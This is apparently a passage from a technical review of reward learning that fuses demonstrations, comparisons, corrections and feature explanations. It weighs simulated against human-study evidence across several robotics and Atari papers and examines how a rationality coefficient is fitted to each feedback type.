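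### Questions that people can answer

The participant who found the comparisons confusing may have run into a flaw in volume removal. The method selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical paths therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the question is useless. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), the method works in practice because the search stops at local optima, which are questions that don't have the highest possible score.

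The replacement is expected information gain, which subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With two identical paths, the robot's uncertainty and the person's are both 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half of the remaining candidates score path A one point higher and the other half score path B one point higher, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit. The person picks the better path 73% of the time, so their uncertainty is 0.84 bits and the gain is 0.16 bits. If the paths differ by five points instead, the gain rises to 0.94 bits.

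In simulation, information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks that Bıyık and colleagues tried, and the simulated humans gave fewer wrong answers to its questions. They then ran user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks, Driver and Tosser, in which a robot tosses an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a physical Fetch robot. Participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

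Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On Driver and Tosser, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of these two tasks, they compared the behaviour learned from each set of questions and preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison on Fetch because computing the best motions for the arm would have taken too long.

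Here the study compared the two methods directly, and the human result agrees with the simulated one. Participants first ranked the features in plain language so that their answers would be consistent. This made them more like simulated humans with fixed weights, which may have contributed to the agreement. The paper also cites later research in which easy questions misled people into thinking the robot hadn't understood something it had learned.

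These studies support a way of choosing comparisons. They did not test combining feedback types, since nobody gave a demonstration. They also do not bear directly on the version of DemPref that 15 people preferred to demonstrations alone, because that version still chose comparisons by volume removal.

### Should demonstrations come first?

The ordering theorem by Bıyık and colleagues applies to a robot that will collect both feedback types anyway. Imagine two robots that receive the same demonstration and ask the same number of comparisons. The early robot gets the demonstration before it chooses its questions, and the late robot gets it afterwards. The proof that the early robot learns at least as much goes as follows:

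1. The early robot's total information is what the demonstration provides, plus what its comparisons add to that.
2. Swap its comparisons for the ones that the late robot chose. The total can't go up, because the early robot had already picked the most informative comparisons given the demonstration.
3. After the swap, the early robot has exactly the same evidence as the late robot. The order in which a fixed set of evidence arrives doesn't change how much information it contains.

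The proof assumes that the person demonstrates according to the choice formula, and that a demonstration is equally informative no matter when they give it. The second assumption is doubtful for real people. Someone who has watched 15 pairs of robot motions may understand the task better and give a better demonstration than at the start, or may be tired and give a worse one.

The second step also has a gap. It holds for a single comparison, but it holds for a series only if the robot chooses the most informative series, which is too hard to compute. DemPref instead picks one comparison at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach has no performance guarantee under information gain. A series chosen without the demonstration could therefore be better, although there is no obvious reason why it often would be.

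The theorem also doesn't cover a person who has time for only one feedback type. Comparisons may be the better choice in that case, since Ghosal and colleagues found that they can be more informative than demonstrations when people's feedback is noisy.

To see how much the order matters, the researchers simulated 100 humans with random reward functions on each of four tasks. Each simulated human gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The demonstration was the path with the highest true reward in a large precomputed set. The researchers raised the demonstration's β from 0.02 to 0.2 because it contained no human error.

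Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small, especially on Fetch. Leaving out the demonstration lowered alignment far more than putting it second did. The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the differences between the two orders very small.

So putting even a flawless demonstration first helped little, and putting a person's less reliable one first would presumably help less. Bıyık and colleagues did not test the order with people. On this evidence, a designer with a practical reason to collect demonstrations later probably loses little by doing so.

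### Atari with human and synthetic labels

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the same two feedback types on a much larger scale, with up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips for each of nine games. Their system first trains an agent to imitate an expert's demonstrations. As the agent keeps playing, the system uses comparisons between clips of its play to train a neural network to predict reward, and the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward.

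In the basic version, the demonstrations affect the reward estimate only indirectly, by helping the agent start out imitating an expert and so reach parts of the game worth comparing. A second version also trains the reward network on the demonstrations, by automatically labelling expert clips as better than the agent's early clips.

An expert game tester recorded all the demonstrations. Most of the comparison labels, however, came from an oracle that read the game's score:

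| Set-up | Demonstrations | Comparison labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | Human | None |
| Comparisons only | None | Synthetic |
| Both | Human | Synthetic in most runs, human in some |
| Both, plus automatic labels | Human | Synthetic and automatic |

With synthetic labels, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in four games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress without demonstrations. In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played poorly.

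Ibarz and colleagues also report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They estimated this from the synthetic runs, counting 750 labels as an hour of work. At that rate, 6,800 labels would take about nine hours, while the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

In the human-labelled runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning provided either 6,800 or 3,400 labels per game. Their labels worked about as well as the oracle's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

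Some of this was due to random mistakes. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, so the 10% error rate of the "mistaken" teacher in the later B-Pref benchmark is at the upper end of this range. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at these rates to the oracle's labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

The rest came from labels that reflected something other than the score. In Breakout and Pong, the human labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes do better by the labeller's standard if it dropped the ball and got an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The labeller also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, which trapped it in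 repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Randomly flipping an oracle's labels can imitate a careless labeller but not one who is rewarding a different goal.

The human labels were worse when judged by the game's score, but that measure may be partly unfair, since an agent that avoids dying in Montezuma's Revenge is doing some of what the labeller wanted. The comparison of learned reward functions also favoured the oracle, because it used the oracle's most successful run for each game, while there was only one human-labelled run. More human labels could make up for some of the difference. In Pong, the agent needed very little synthetic feedback, but it kept improving as the number of human labels grew.

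Like the DemPref study, the Atari experiments included no human-labelled run without demonstrations, so the evidence that demonstrations improve on comparisons alone comes only from synthetic labels. The earlier Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues did use contractors' comparisons alone, but they can't serve as the missing baseline because they trained the agent with a different algorithm, which greatly affects scores. Without demonstrations, the older algorithm scored about 10,000 on Beamrider and 0 on Enduro, while the newer one scored about 3,000 and 1,600 with a similar number of labels.

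The version with automatic labels had no human-labelled runs either. It is the closest to DemPref because it is the only version in which both demonstrations and comparisons train the reward network.

### Which claims had a human test?

| Claim | Simulated result | Human test | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DemPref: one demonstration speeds up learning from comparisons | With 10 comparisons, it matched 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone | None, since no group used comparisons alone | Untested with people |
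| DemPref: more demonstrations help further | Mixed, and worse on Fetch | None | Unsettled even in simulation |
| DemPref: one demonstration and 15 comparisons beat five demonstrations | Roughly a tie, by design | 15 people judged it better at the task and preferred it, but did not find it easier | Supported by participants' judgements |
| Demonstrations should come before comparisons | Small but consistent advantage, plus a theorem | None | Untested with people |
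| Information gain chooses better comparisons than volume removal | Faster learning and fewer wrong answers | 15 and 12 people found the questions easier, and the 15 preferred the learned behaviour | Supported, but not a test of fusion |
| Atari: adding comparisons improves on imitation | Better in seven of nine games | Human labels matched synthetic ones in most games, but did clearly worse in three | Probably holds in most games |
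| Atari: adding demonstrations improves on comparisons alone | Large gains in four games, harm in one | None, since every human-labelled run used demonstrations | Untested with people |

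## Do corrections, feature labels and explanations add as much when real people give them?

Demonstrations and plain comparisons leave out much of what a person wants from a robot. The person can fill some of the gaps by pushing the robot partway through a motion, naming the feature that decided a comparison, or explaining a choice in words. Each of these improved learning in simulation. The best evidence from real people is for naming features, where a study with 10 participants repeated the comparison made in simulation. For corrections, the user study by Mehta and Losey compared whole methods, so it can't show how much the corrections contributed. In one case, explanations given by the robot helped real people, although such explanations had made a simulated human less useful.

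### One loss for three feedback types

The neural network in the method by Mehta and Losey learns from pairs of paths in which one should score higher. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log [exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)))]

where R is the network's score for a path. The fraction is the choice formula with β = 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two paths score the same, 0.31 when the better one leads by one point, and 0.05 when it leads by three.

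The pairs come from a different place for each feedback type:

- A demonstration should outscore distorted copies of itself, which the program makes by bending the path smoothly at random.
- A correction should outscore both the stretch of motion that the person interrupted and distorted copies of the correction.
- A comparison already is a pair. The program adds no distorted copies, because the chosen path may only be the better of two bad ones.

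The method then adds up the losses for all three feedback types.

Using the distorted copies requires the strong assumption that whatever the person did is better than anything close to it. Someone who can't reach the far side of the table will stop short in every demonstration, and the network will learn that stopping short is better than going a little further. Mehta and Losey, who give this example, suggest that comparisons could reveal the problem, since people can judge a path they can't demonstrate. But their method has no step for detecting which feedback type is biased.

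### Seven mixes in simulation

Fifteen simulated humans taught a robot arm the two coffee-carrying tasks, keeping the cup low and keeping it away from the laptop. Each gave six inputs, split evenly among the feedback types in use. Mehta and Losey tested all seven combinations: each type alone, each pair, and all three together. Using all three types, with two inputs of each, led to significantly lower regret than the other six combinations.

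Adding a second feedback type did not always help. Six corrections led to lower regret than three corrections and three comparisons. Corrections alone, and corrections with demonstrations, did better than the four remaining mixes. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the simulated humans gave all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward estimate but gave each correction in response to what the robot had just learned. Some of the apparent benefit of corrections may therefore come from giving feedback in rounds, which people could also do with demonstrations.

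The full mix also had lower regret than three existing methods:

- Behaviour cloning copies the person's actions without learning a reward function.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a reward function by contrasting the person's behaviour with the robot's own attempts.
- The Atari method is the one by Ibarz and colleagues, which uses demonstrations and then comparisons.

Another simulation compared the new method with two older methods that learn from corrections using features supplied by a programmer. Ten simulated humans gave one demonstration and 19 corrections per task. The older methods did as well as the new one or better when they had every relevant feature, but only as well or worse when a feature was missing.

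### Four whole methods and 15 people

For the user study, Mehta and Losey had 15 people teach a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to reach a goal while keeping away from the participant, and five to scoop with a cup and then pour. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, they could compute regret against an ideal path. Each participant used all four methods and gave six inputs to each.

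| Method | What participants gave |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations |
| AIRL | 6 demonstrations |
| Atari method | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |

On the keeping-away task, the full method had significantly lower regret than all three baselines. On the other two tasks, its regret was significantly lower than that of AIRL and the Atari method, but not significantly lower than that of behaviour cloning. Participants rated it a better learner than all three. They also preferred it to AIRL and the Atari method for future use, but showed no significant preference for it over behaviour cloning.

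Waiting time may have influenced that preference. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes with the full method and with behaviour cloning, but more than 15 with the other two, which participants liked less. Mehta and Losey acknowledge this confound.

Participants did not find it significantly easier to give feedback with the full method (p = 0.185 to 0.7, depending on the baseline). They also did not report liking varied feedback significantly more after using it (p = 0.427 to 0.689). With 15 participants, the study could have missed small differences, but it found no evidence that people enjoy variety for its own sake.

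Nobody ran the seven mixes with people, so the study can't separate the benefit of three feedback types from that of a different learning algorithm. The simulations suggest that both matter, though either finding could change with people. With only six demonstrations, the new learner had higher regret than behaviour cloning, so its eventual lead over behaviour cloning must have come from the added feedback types. It had lower regret than the Atari method when both learned from demonstrations and comparisons, so part of that lead came from the algorithm.

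One detail of the user study suggests that people may use corrections differently from simulated humans. With behaviour cloning and AIRL, participants could correct part of the motion instead of demonstrating all of it. None did, because after two demonstrations the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. Correcting a motion makes sense only when most of it is right. The simulated humans never had to judge whether a motion was good enough to correct, because the experimenters fixed the number of corrections in advance. They also fixed it for participants using the full method, although the algorithm lets people choose. People free to choose might give fewer corrections, or give them later.

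### Asking which feature mattered

A comparison records which path a person prefers but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that the learner may attribute the preference to a feature that only happened to accompany the preferred paths, and then fail when the two no longer occur together.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore add a second question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They model the answer as another noisy choice:

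P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference between the paths on f)

A person is likely to name a feature if they care about it and the two paths differ a lot on it. Suppose there are only two features, and distance from the laptop accounts for 2 points of the difference in reward while height accounts for 1. At β = 1, the person names distance from the laptop 73% of the time. With seven features, as in the experiments, naming one can provide up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit for the comparison itself.

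The experiments used a driving simulator with features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars. Simulated users with 20 different reward functions answered up to 40 queries each. Basu and colleagues varied how these users behaved:

- **Oracle users** made no mistakes. Adding the feature question significantly reduced regret and raised the probability that the learner gave to the true weights.
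- **Noisy users** made errors at rates based on a pilot with a few real people. The feature question still improved all four measures of accuracy.
- **Users with unexpected noise** were more or less careful about features than the learner assumed. Results fell between those for comparisons alone and those for an oracle, so careless feature answers did little harm. But the errors were random, and no simulated user consistently named the wrong feature.
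- **Users who could say "I don't know"** skipped the feature question when all features mattered about equally. In a test with one reward function, this raised the learner's belief in nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8.

In a follow-up to the last experiment, Basu and colleagues built skipping into the learner's model of the user. This made the model more accurate, but learning got worse, with belief in nearly correct weights falling to 0.23. They suspect that the model interacts badly with volume removal, the rule they used to select questions.

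In the pilot, asking about features also changed how people answered the comparisons. The estimated β was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. For two paths that differ by one point, this would cut the error rate from 17% to less than 1%. This may be partly because the algorithm picks pairs that differ on only a few features when a feature question will follow, and such pairs are easier to compare. Pilot participants also felt that the feature question helped them compare. A simulator with one fixed β for both methods would not have reproduced this effect. It is not entirely clear how the noisy simulation handled it, because the caption of one plot appears to swap the β values of 5 and 2 between the two methods.

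In the main user study, 10 students with driving experience answered 20 queries of each kind. They then compared the two learned driving styles in 10 new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements about the car, including one about whether they would like to ride in it.

This is good evidence because Basu and colleagues compared the same two kinds of query in simulation and with people. The size of the gain is harder to compare because the measures differed, as they did in the DemPref studies. The comparison also favours feature questions, because twenty queries that include them contain up to 40 answers, and neither the simulations nor the study gave the plain comparisons extra queries to compensate. Participants didn't seem to mind the additional work, and rated the usefulness of the feature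 questions at 5.8 out of 7 on average.

### Learning from what people leave out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people who compare two options to also say which is better on each feature and to describe the features that matter. The learner treats any feature missing from the description as irrelevant. If someone prefers one of two mushrooms and mentions only its colour, the learner can swap the weights of the two mushrooms and keep the same answer. When a person mentions one of six features, a single answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

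In the first simulation, an oracle supplied the comparison, the preference on each feature, and a correct list of the relevant features. The full method, which used all three, learned faster than methods that used comparisons alone or comparisons with only one of the other two. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. A second simulation, about choosing flights, used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4, a language model, converted these into lists of relevant features, and the full method again did better than comparisons alone.

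Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online to answer 30 questions each in the mushroom task. One group of 12 gave plain comparisons, another added preferences on each feature, and the third used the full method, which added both these preferences and descriptions. The full method again learned fastest, especially when few features mattered, and the three methods ranked in the same order as with the oracle. The paper shows the size of the gain only as plotted curves, for both the oracle and the participants.

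However, the researchers gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so a participant resembled an oracle that sometimes makes arithmetic errors. This is also an easy test of the method's riskiest assumption, that unmentioned features don't matter. Participants could read the relevant features off the reward function, whereas people describing their own wishes might omit a feature that seems too obvious to mention, such as keeping a coffee cup upright. Peng and colleagues reduce the effect of such omissions by swapping only values that appear in the pair, so if both paths keep the cup upright, the learner draws no conclusion about tilting it.

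People who added preferences on each feature found it harder to describe what they preferred, felt more frustrated and took longer than people who only made comparisons. People who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in any of the three over the comparison-only group. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing important features is a more natural way to give feedback. But the groups were small and contained different people, so chance could also explain why those with the most to do reported less trouble.

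### Reasons in people's own words

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people write a reason after each comparison. GPT-4 picks out the features mentioned and labels each as good or bad and as high or low. If someone liked a robot because it moved slowly, the program finds the slowest stretch of the preferred clip and trains the reward network to score that stretch higher. After a complaint, it trains the network to score the relevant stretch lower.

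The simulated version used no language. An oracle compared clips of two standard simulated robots, Cheetah and Reacher, and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. It also highlighted moments when one feature crossed a threshold. The feature was forward speed for Cheetah, which has to run, and distance from the target for Reacher, which has to touch it. The standard reward functions for these tasks depend mainly on these two features, so the highlights came close to revealing the reward function. Learning was faster from 200 comparisons with highlights than from 400 without them.

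For the human test, Holk and colleagues used a different task, where a robot had to reach a goal while moving among people. There were two groups of 20 online participants. Each group gave 400 comparisons, and one could also write reasons. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6. Since both groups gave the same number of comparisons, the study did not test whether people who give reasons need only half as many.

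Participants' written reasons were much less complete than the oracle's highlights, covering 61% of their preferences. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on the feature 86% of the time and on whether the comment was positive or negative 77% of the time. About 12% of the time, it also added features that the participant hadn't mentioned. It is encouraging that the method still did better.

But the two groups' feedback may have differed in more than the reasons. The researchers pooled the answers within each group, so a few careful participants could have made one method look better. Writing a reason may also have led people to choose more carefully, as the feature questions seemed to do in the pilot by Basu and colleagues. Training a robot on the comparisons from the group that wrote reasons, but without the reasons, would have shown how much the reasons added. Participants did not rate the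 trained robots, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred the higher-scoring one.

### When the robot explains what it needs

A robot can also use an explanation to get better feedback. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first looks for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't attending to them. It then names one of these features and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high weight and the other features a low one. In simulation, this worked better than asking about random features.

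Twelve people then gave extra demonstrations on a real robot arm under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot named the unclear feature. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the extra demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. In the other two conditions, they made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

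The improvement depended on the weights. When the learner weighted all features equally, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When it applied the special weights in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. More feedback from real people therefore made the result worse unless the weights reflected which parts of it were reliable. Explanations are useful here largely because they are evidence that the person attended to a particular feature. They did not significantly reduce the workload, and participants did not clearly prefer any condition.

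In the later *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues ask for comparisons instead of extra demonstrations, and their results with simulated humans differ from those with real people. For a standard learner that starts from the initial demonstrations, telling the simulated human which feature to focus on led to worse final results than giving no instruction. When the researchers gave 12 participants the same kind of instruction, the standard learner did significantly better after 10 questions (p = 0.001). Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload.

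The simulator's assumptions probably explain much of this. The simulated human takes every relevant feature into account in every answer unless an instruction names one to focus on. It then ignores the others, so the learner gets no information about how to balance them against the named feature. Real people struggle to keep four objectives in mind, so they may gain more from focusing on one than the learner loses. The number of questions may also matter, because the disadvantage in simulation developed as answers accumulated, and participants answered only 10 questions per task.

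The same study supports another part of the method, in which the robot discards what the demonstrations suggested about poorly covered features before it asks any questions. This improved results by 11% after 10 questions in simulation, and it also helped significantly in the user study. But a simulated human still supplied the initial demonstrations in the user study and participants only answered comparisons, so real people gave just one of the two feedback types being combined.

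### Where simulation and user study match

A user study directly tests a simulated result only if it repeats the same comparison. If the task, the amount of feedback or the baseline differs, a good result with people supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the simulation predicted the benefit correctly.

| What the method adds | Same comparison with people? | Outcome with people |
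| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections, as part of a three-type mix (Mehta and Losey) | Yes for the full method against three baselines, no for the seven mixes | Beat all three baselines on one task and two of them on the others |
| A question about which feature mattered (Basu and colleagues) | Yes | Same winner, chosen 74% of the time |
| Feature preferences and descriptions (Peng and colleagues) | Yes, but participants applied reward functions they were given | Same winner |
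| Written reasons (Holk and colleagues) | No, the task, the amount of feedback and the form of the reasons all changed | Reward just over 0.8, against about 0.6 |
| Naming an unclear feature before more demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | No, the alternatives were different | Helped only with special weights |
| Naming an unclear feature before comparisons (Merker and colleagues) | Yes | Helped the standard learner, which did worse with it in simulation |

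## Does weighting feedback types by measured reliability work with real people?

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, extra demonstrations from real people helped only when the learner gave more weight to the feature those people had been attending to. A designer can apply the same idea to whole feedback types by measuring how reliably a person gives demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands, and setting a separate rationality coefficient, β, for each.

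Ghosal and colleagues tested this weighting with seven people. Using measured values of β improved learning from demonstrations and was particularly helpful when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no clear difference to learning from comparisons alone. These results agree with the simulations, but it's hard to say how large the benefit would be elsewhere because the researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult.

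### Measuring β

Feedback about an unknown reward doesn't reveal β by itself, because the choice formula depends only on β times the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, which both the person and the system know. Ghosal and colleagues therefore tell the person what earns points, ask for feedback based on those points, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable:

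fitted β = the β that maximises Σ log P(feedback | known reward, β)

Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons in which the better path is always worth 1 more, and gets 15 right. The fitted β is ln(15/5), or about 1.1, because the choice formula predicts 75% correct answers at that value. The system repeats the calculation for each feedback type.

In simulation, 20 pieces of feedback per type, five for each of four known rewards, were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. But if a person makes no mistakes during calibration, the best-fitting β is infinite. Someone who gets 5% of comparisons wrong still has a 36% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly, so a practical system would need an upper limit on β.

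Weighting one feedback type against another may not require calibration. If demonstrations and comparisons express the same reward, researchers could estimate the ratio between their βs from enough of both, even without knowing the reward's scale. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a system could estimate β while averaging over possible rewards, but they leave methods without calibration to future work.

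The fitted β determines how strongly each answer changes the system's beliefs. It also determines which feedback type the system predicts will be most informative, and therefore which type it requests next.

### Why it is worse to trust people too much

Suppose the coffee-carrying robot initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities. Either the person minds it carrying coffee over the laptop, in which case the path around the laptop is worth 1 more than the path over it, or the person doesn't care and chooses at random. The person does mind, but picks the path over the laptop by mistake.

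| What the person has answered so far | Belief that they mind the laptop, at β = 1 | The same belief, at β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mistake | 35% | 0.009% |
| One mistake and four correct answers | 71% | 0.15% |
| Five correct answers | 87% | 97% |

At β = 10, the robot assumes that someone who minded the laptop would almost never make this mistake, so it concludes that the person doesn't care. The robot would need 14 correct answers to outweigh the mistake, compared with two at β = 1. Underestimating β does much less harm. If the person makes no mistakes, a robot that assumes β = 1 is just less certain after five answers than it could be.

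Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of the first point. If someone picks an option with a lower reward than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall). The true reward therefore looks exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises.

They also argue that underestimating β is safe when people never err, because the true reward is then a best-fitting explanation at any β. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim isn't true in general. Suppose the robot also considered a third possibility, that the path around the laptop is worth 5 more. At β = 1, the correct choice has a probability of 99% under this reward and 73% under the true reward, so the exaggerated reward fits better.

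Simulation still supports the advice to use a low guess for β. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β made the estimated weights less accurate but barely changed regret.

### Random errors and biased planning

The main simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward function gave each of four colours a value. The learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions using five pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared a default β of 1, a fitted β, and an oracle method that used the true β. When the simulated people made many random errors, fitting β gave much lower regret than the default and almost the same regret as the oracle.

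Biased planners are a harder test because no value of β describes them correctly. A low β can still help by making the learner give their demonstrations less weight. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. The oracle method, which was given the exact bias in these tests, often did much better than fitting β.

In a test that combined myopia with extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle method, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, as long as the myopia was fairly mild. With myopic stop commands, the improvement was slight and not significant.

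Much of the benefit seems to come from not overestimating how reliable people are. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, it performed more like the fitted value, and when they raised it to 5, it performed even worse than at 1. A designer who can't fit β could therefore get some of the benefit by assuming a low value.

Fitting may have failed for optimism partly because the best β varied from one reward function to another. A value measured on one known reward is then of little use for predicting how the person will behave under a different one. For myopia, the best β was much more stable.

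The other problem is that some biases leave the reward unidentifiable. The system learns from a demonstration by inferring which reward would lead a noisy but unbiased person to act this way. This works only if the biased person's behaviour is closer to what the true reward predicts than to what other rewards predict. The behaviour was about equally far from every candidate reward's prediction under extreme optimism or pessimism, and about equally close to all of them under severe myopia, so the learner could not identify the true reward in either case, whatever the value of β.

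In the coffee task, for example, someone who thinks only about the next few centimetres may start moving toward the laptop whether or not they mind passing over it. A model with a low β could describe these movements quite well and still provide no information about what the person wants, so a good statistical fit is not enough to show that the system has learned the right reward.

### Why comparisons can beat demonstrations

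When people are very unreliable, the system can learn more from their choice between two carefully selected paths than from a demonstration. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial problem, and a version with the coffee cup shows roughly how the numbers work.

Suppose the person wants a low path, a high path, a path to the left of the laptop or a path to the right of it, and there are 24 possible paths. Under each of these four wishes, one path is worth 3, five are worth 1, twelve are worth 0, five are worth −1 and one is worth −3. The best comparison depends on β. At β = 0.1, it is between opposite extremes, such as the far-left and far-right paths. At β = 1, it is between a horizontal extreme and a vertical one, such as the far-left and highest paths, because each of the four wishes favours one of these paths over the other.

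| Assumed β for both types | Information from a demonstration | Information from the best comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.008 bits | 0.031 bits |
| 1 | 0.85 bits | 0.72 bits |

At β = 1, a demonstration is more informative because it can identify any one of the four wishes, while a comparison can at best narrow them down to two. At β = 0.1, the person is almost equally likely to demonstrate any of the 24 paths, most of which give little information about the wish. The comparison leaves out those uninformative paths and provides nearly four times as much information. The gridworld simulations showed the same reversal.

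This undermines the rule, followed by methods such as DemPref, that a system should always start with demonstrations. Larian and colleagues found an advantage for small numbers of demonstrations, but it depended on a teacher who never made mistakes. Someone who struggles with the controls may be better off answering comparisons from the start.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the effects of β's two roles separately. In one simulation, comparisons were nearly flawless (β = 10) and demonstrations nearly random (β = 0.1), while the default for both was 1. Using the correct β to choose questions was especially important here, because the default values treated both feedback types as equally reliable.

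In another simulation, the default β was 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. The correct β now mattered more for interpreting answers. Even with the wrong β, the system mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were.

### Seven people in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58 for the user study. Each participant received five reward functions, one after another, which stated how many points each tile colour was worth. Participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward function, or 25 of each type per person.

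Demonstrations were much harder to give than comparisons. In a demonstration, the participant used the arrow keys to steer a marker that moved six steps a second and kept going in the same direction if they didn't press a key in time. A full demonstration of 25 steps lasted about four seconds. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see both paths and the number of steps each spent on every colour, so they could work out the better path by arithmetic.

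To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four, then tried to infer the fifth. This produced 35 trials, five per person. They compared the regret from the fitted β with the regret from a default of 1:

| What the system learned from | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
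| Its own choice of the two types | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

Participants answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the default β of 1 underestimated their reliability. The simulations had suggested that this would do little harm, which explains the result for comparisons. Demonstrations contained many more errors, and the default overestimated their reliability. When the system could choose the feedback type, a fitted β helped it both to interpret demonstrations cautiously and to ask for more comparisons.

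This is encouraging because the errors came from people and not from the choice formula. The fitted β helped even though no value of β exactly describes a mistake like reacting too late and sliding past a turn.

But the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The error bars in the paper treat the 35 trials as independent, and if the significance tests do the same, they don't account for each person having contributed five trials. The calibration data for those five trials also overlap. With only seven participants, one or two very clumsy demonstrators could have strongly affected the average.

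The design also favoured fitting a reliability value to each feedback type, because the researchers chose an interface that made demonstrations hard and comparisons easy. A single default value was therefore likely to suit one type badly. With a good joystick or a slower game, the advantage of fitting might have been much smaller. Participants also gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice with the game may have made the comparisons easier still.

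The study compared measured reliability only with a default β of 1, so it doesn't show that the system needed to measure each person's reliability. A low default for both types might have achieved much of the same benefit. It would have made the system more cautious about demonstrations, and might also have led the system to ask for comparisons, because they are the more informative type when β is low for both.

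The system chose between feedback types only after participants had given all their feedback. The study therefore tests whether a system can pick useful feedback from a record, but not how people respond when a robot keeps switching between types of request.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that participants worked from a list of points. They used the same kind of list for calibration and testing, with the same colours and a similar scale. A person's own wishes for a robot carrying coffee don't come with points. Someone who adds up scores accurately may still be unsure how much height to trade for distance from the laptop, and their β for that choice could be much lower. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes people can adopt a reward function on request. They cite a driving-simulator study by Schrum and colleagues (2022) as a case where this worked well.

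### INQUIRE: choosing a feedback type without measuring reliability

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and approve-or-disapprove ratings. At each step, it finds the most informative question of each type and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. Unlike the system in the user study above, it uses the same β of 20 for every type. The researchers chose this value by trying different settings, without measuring how people respond.

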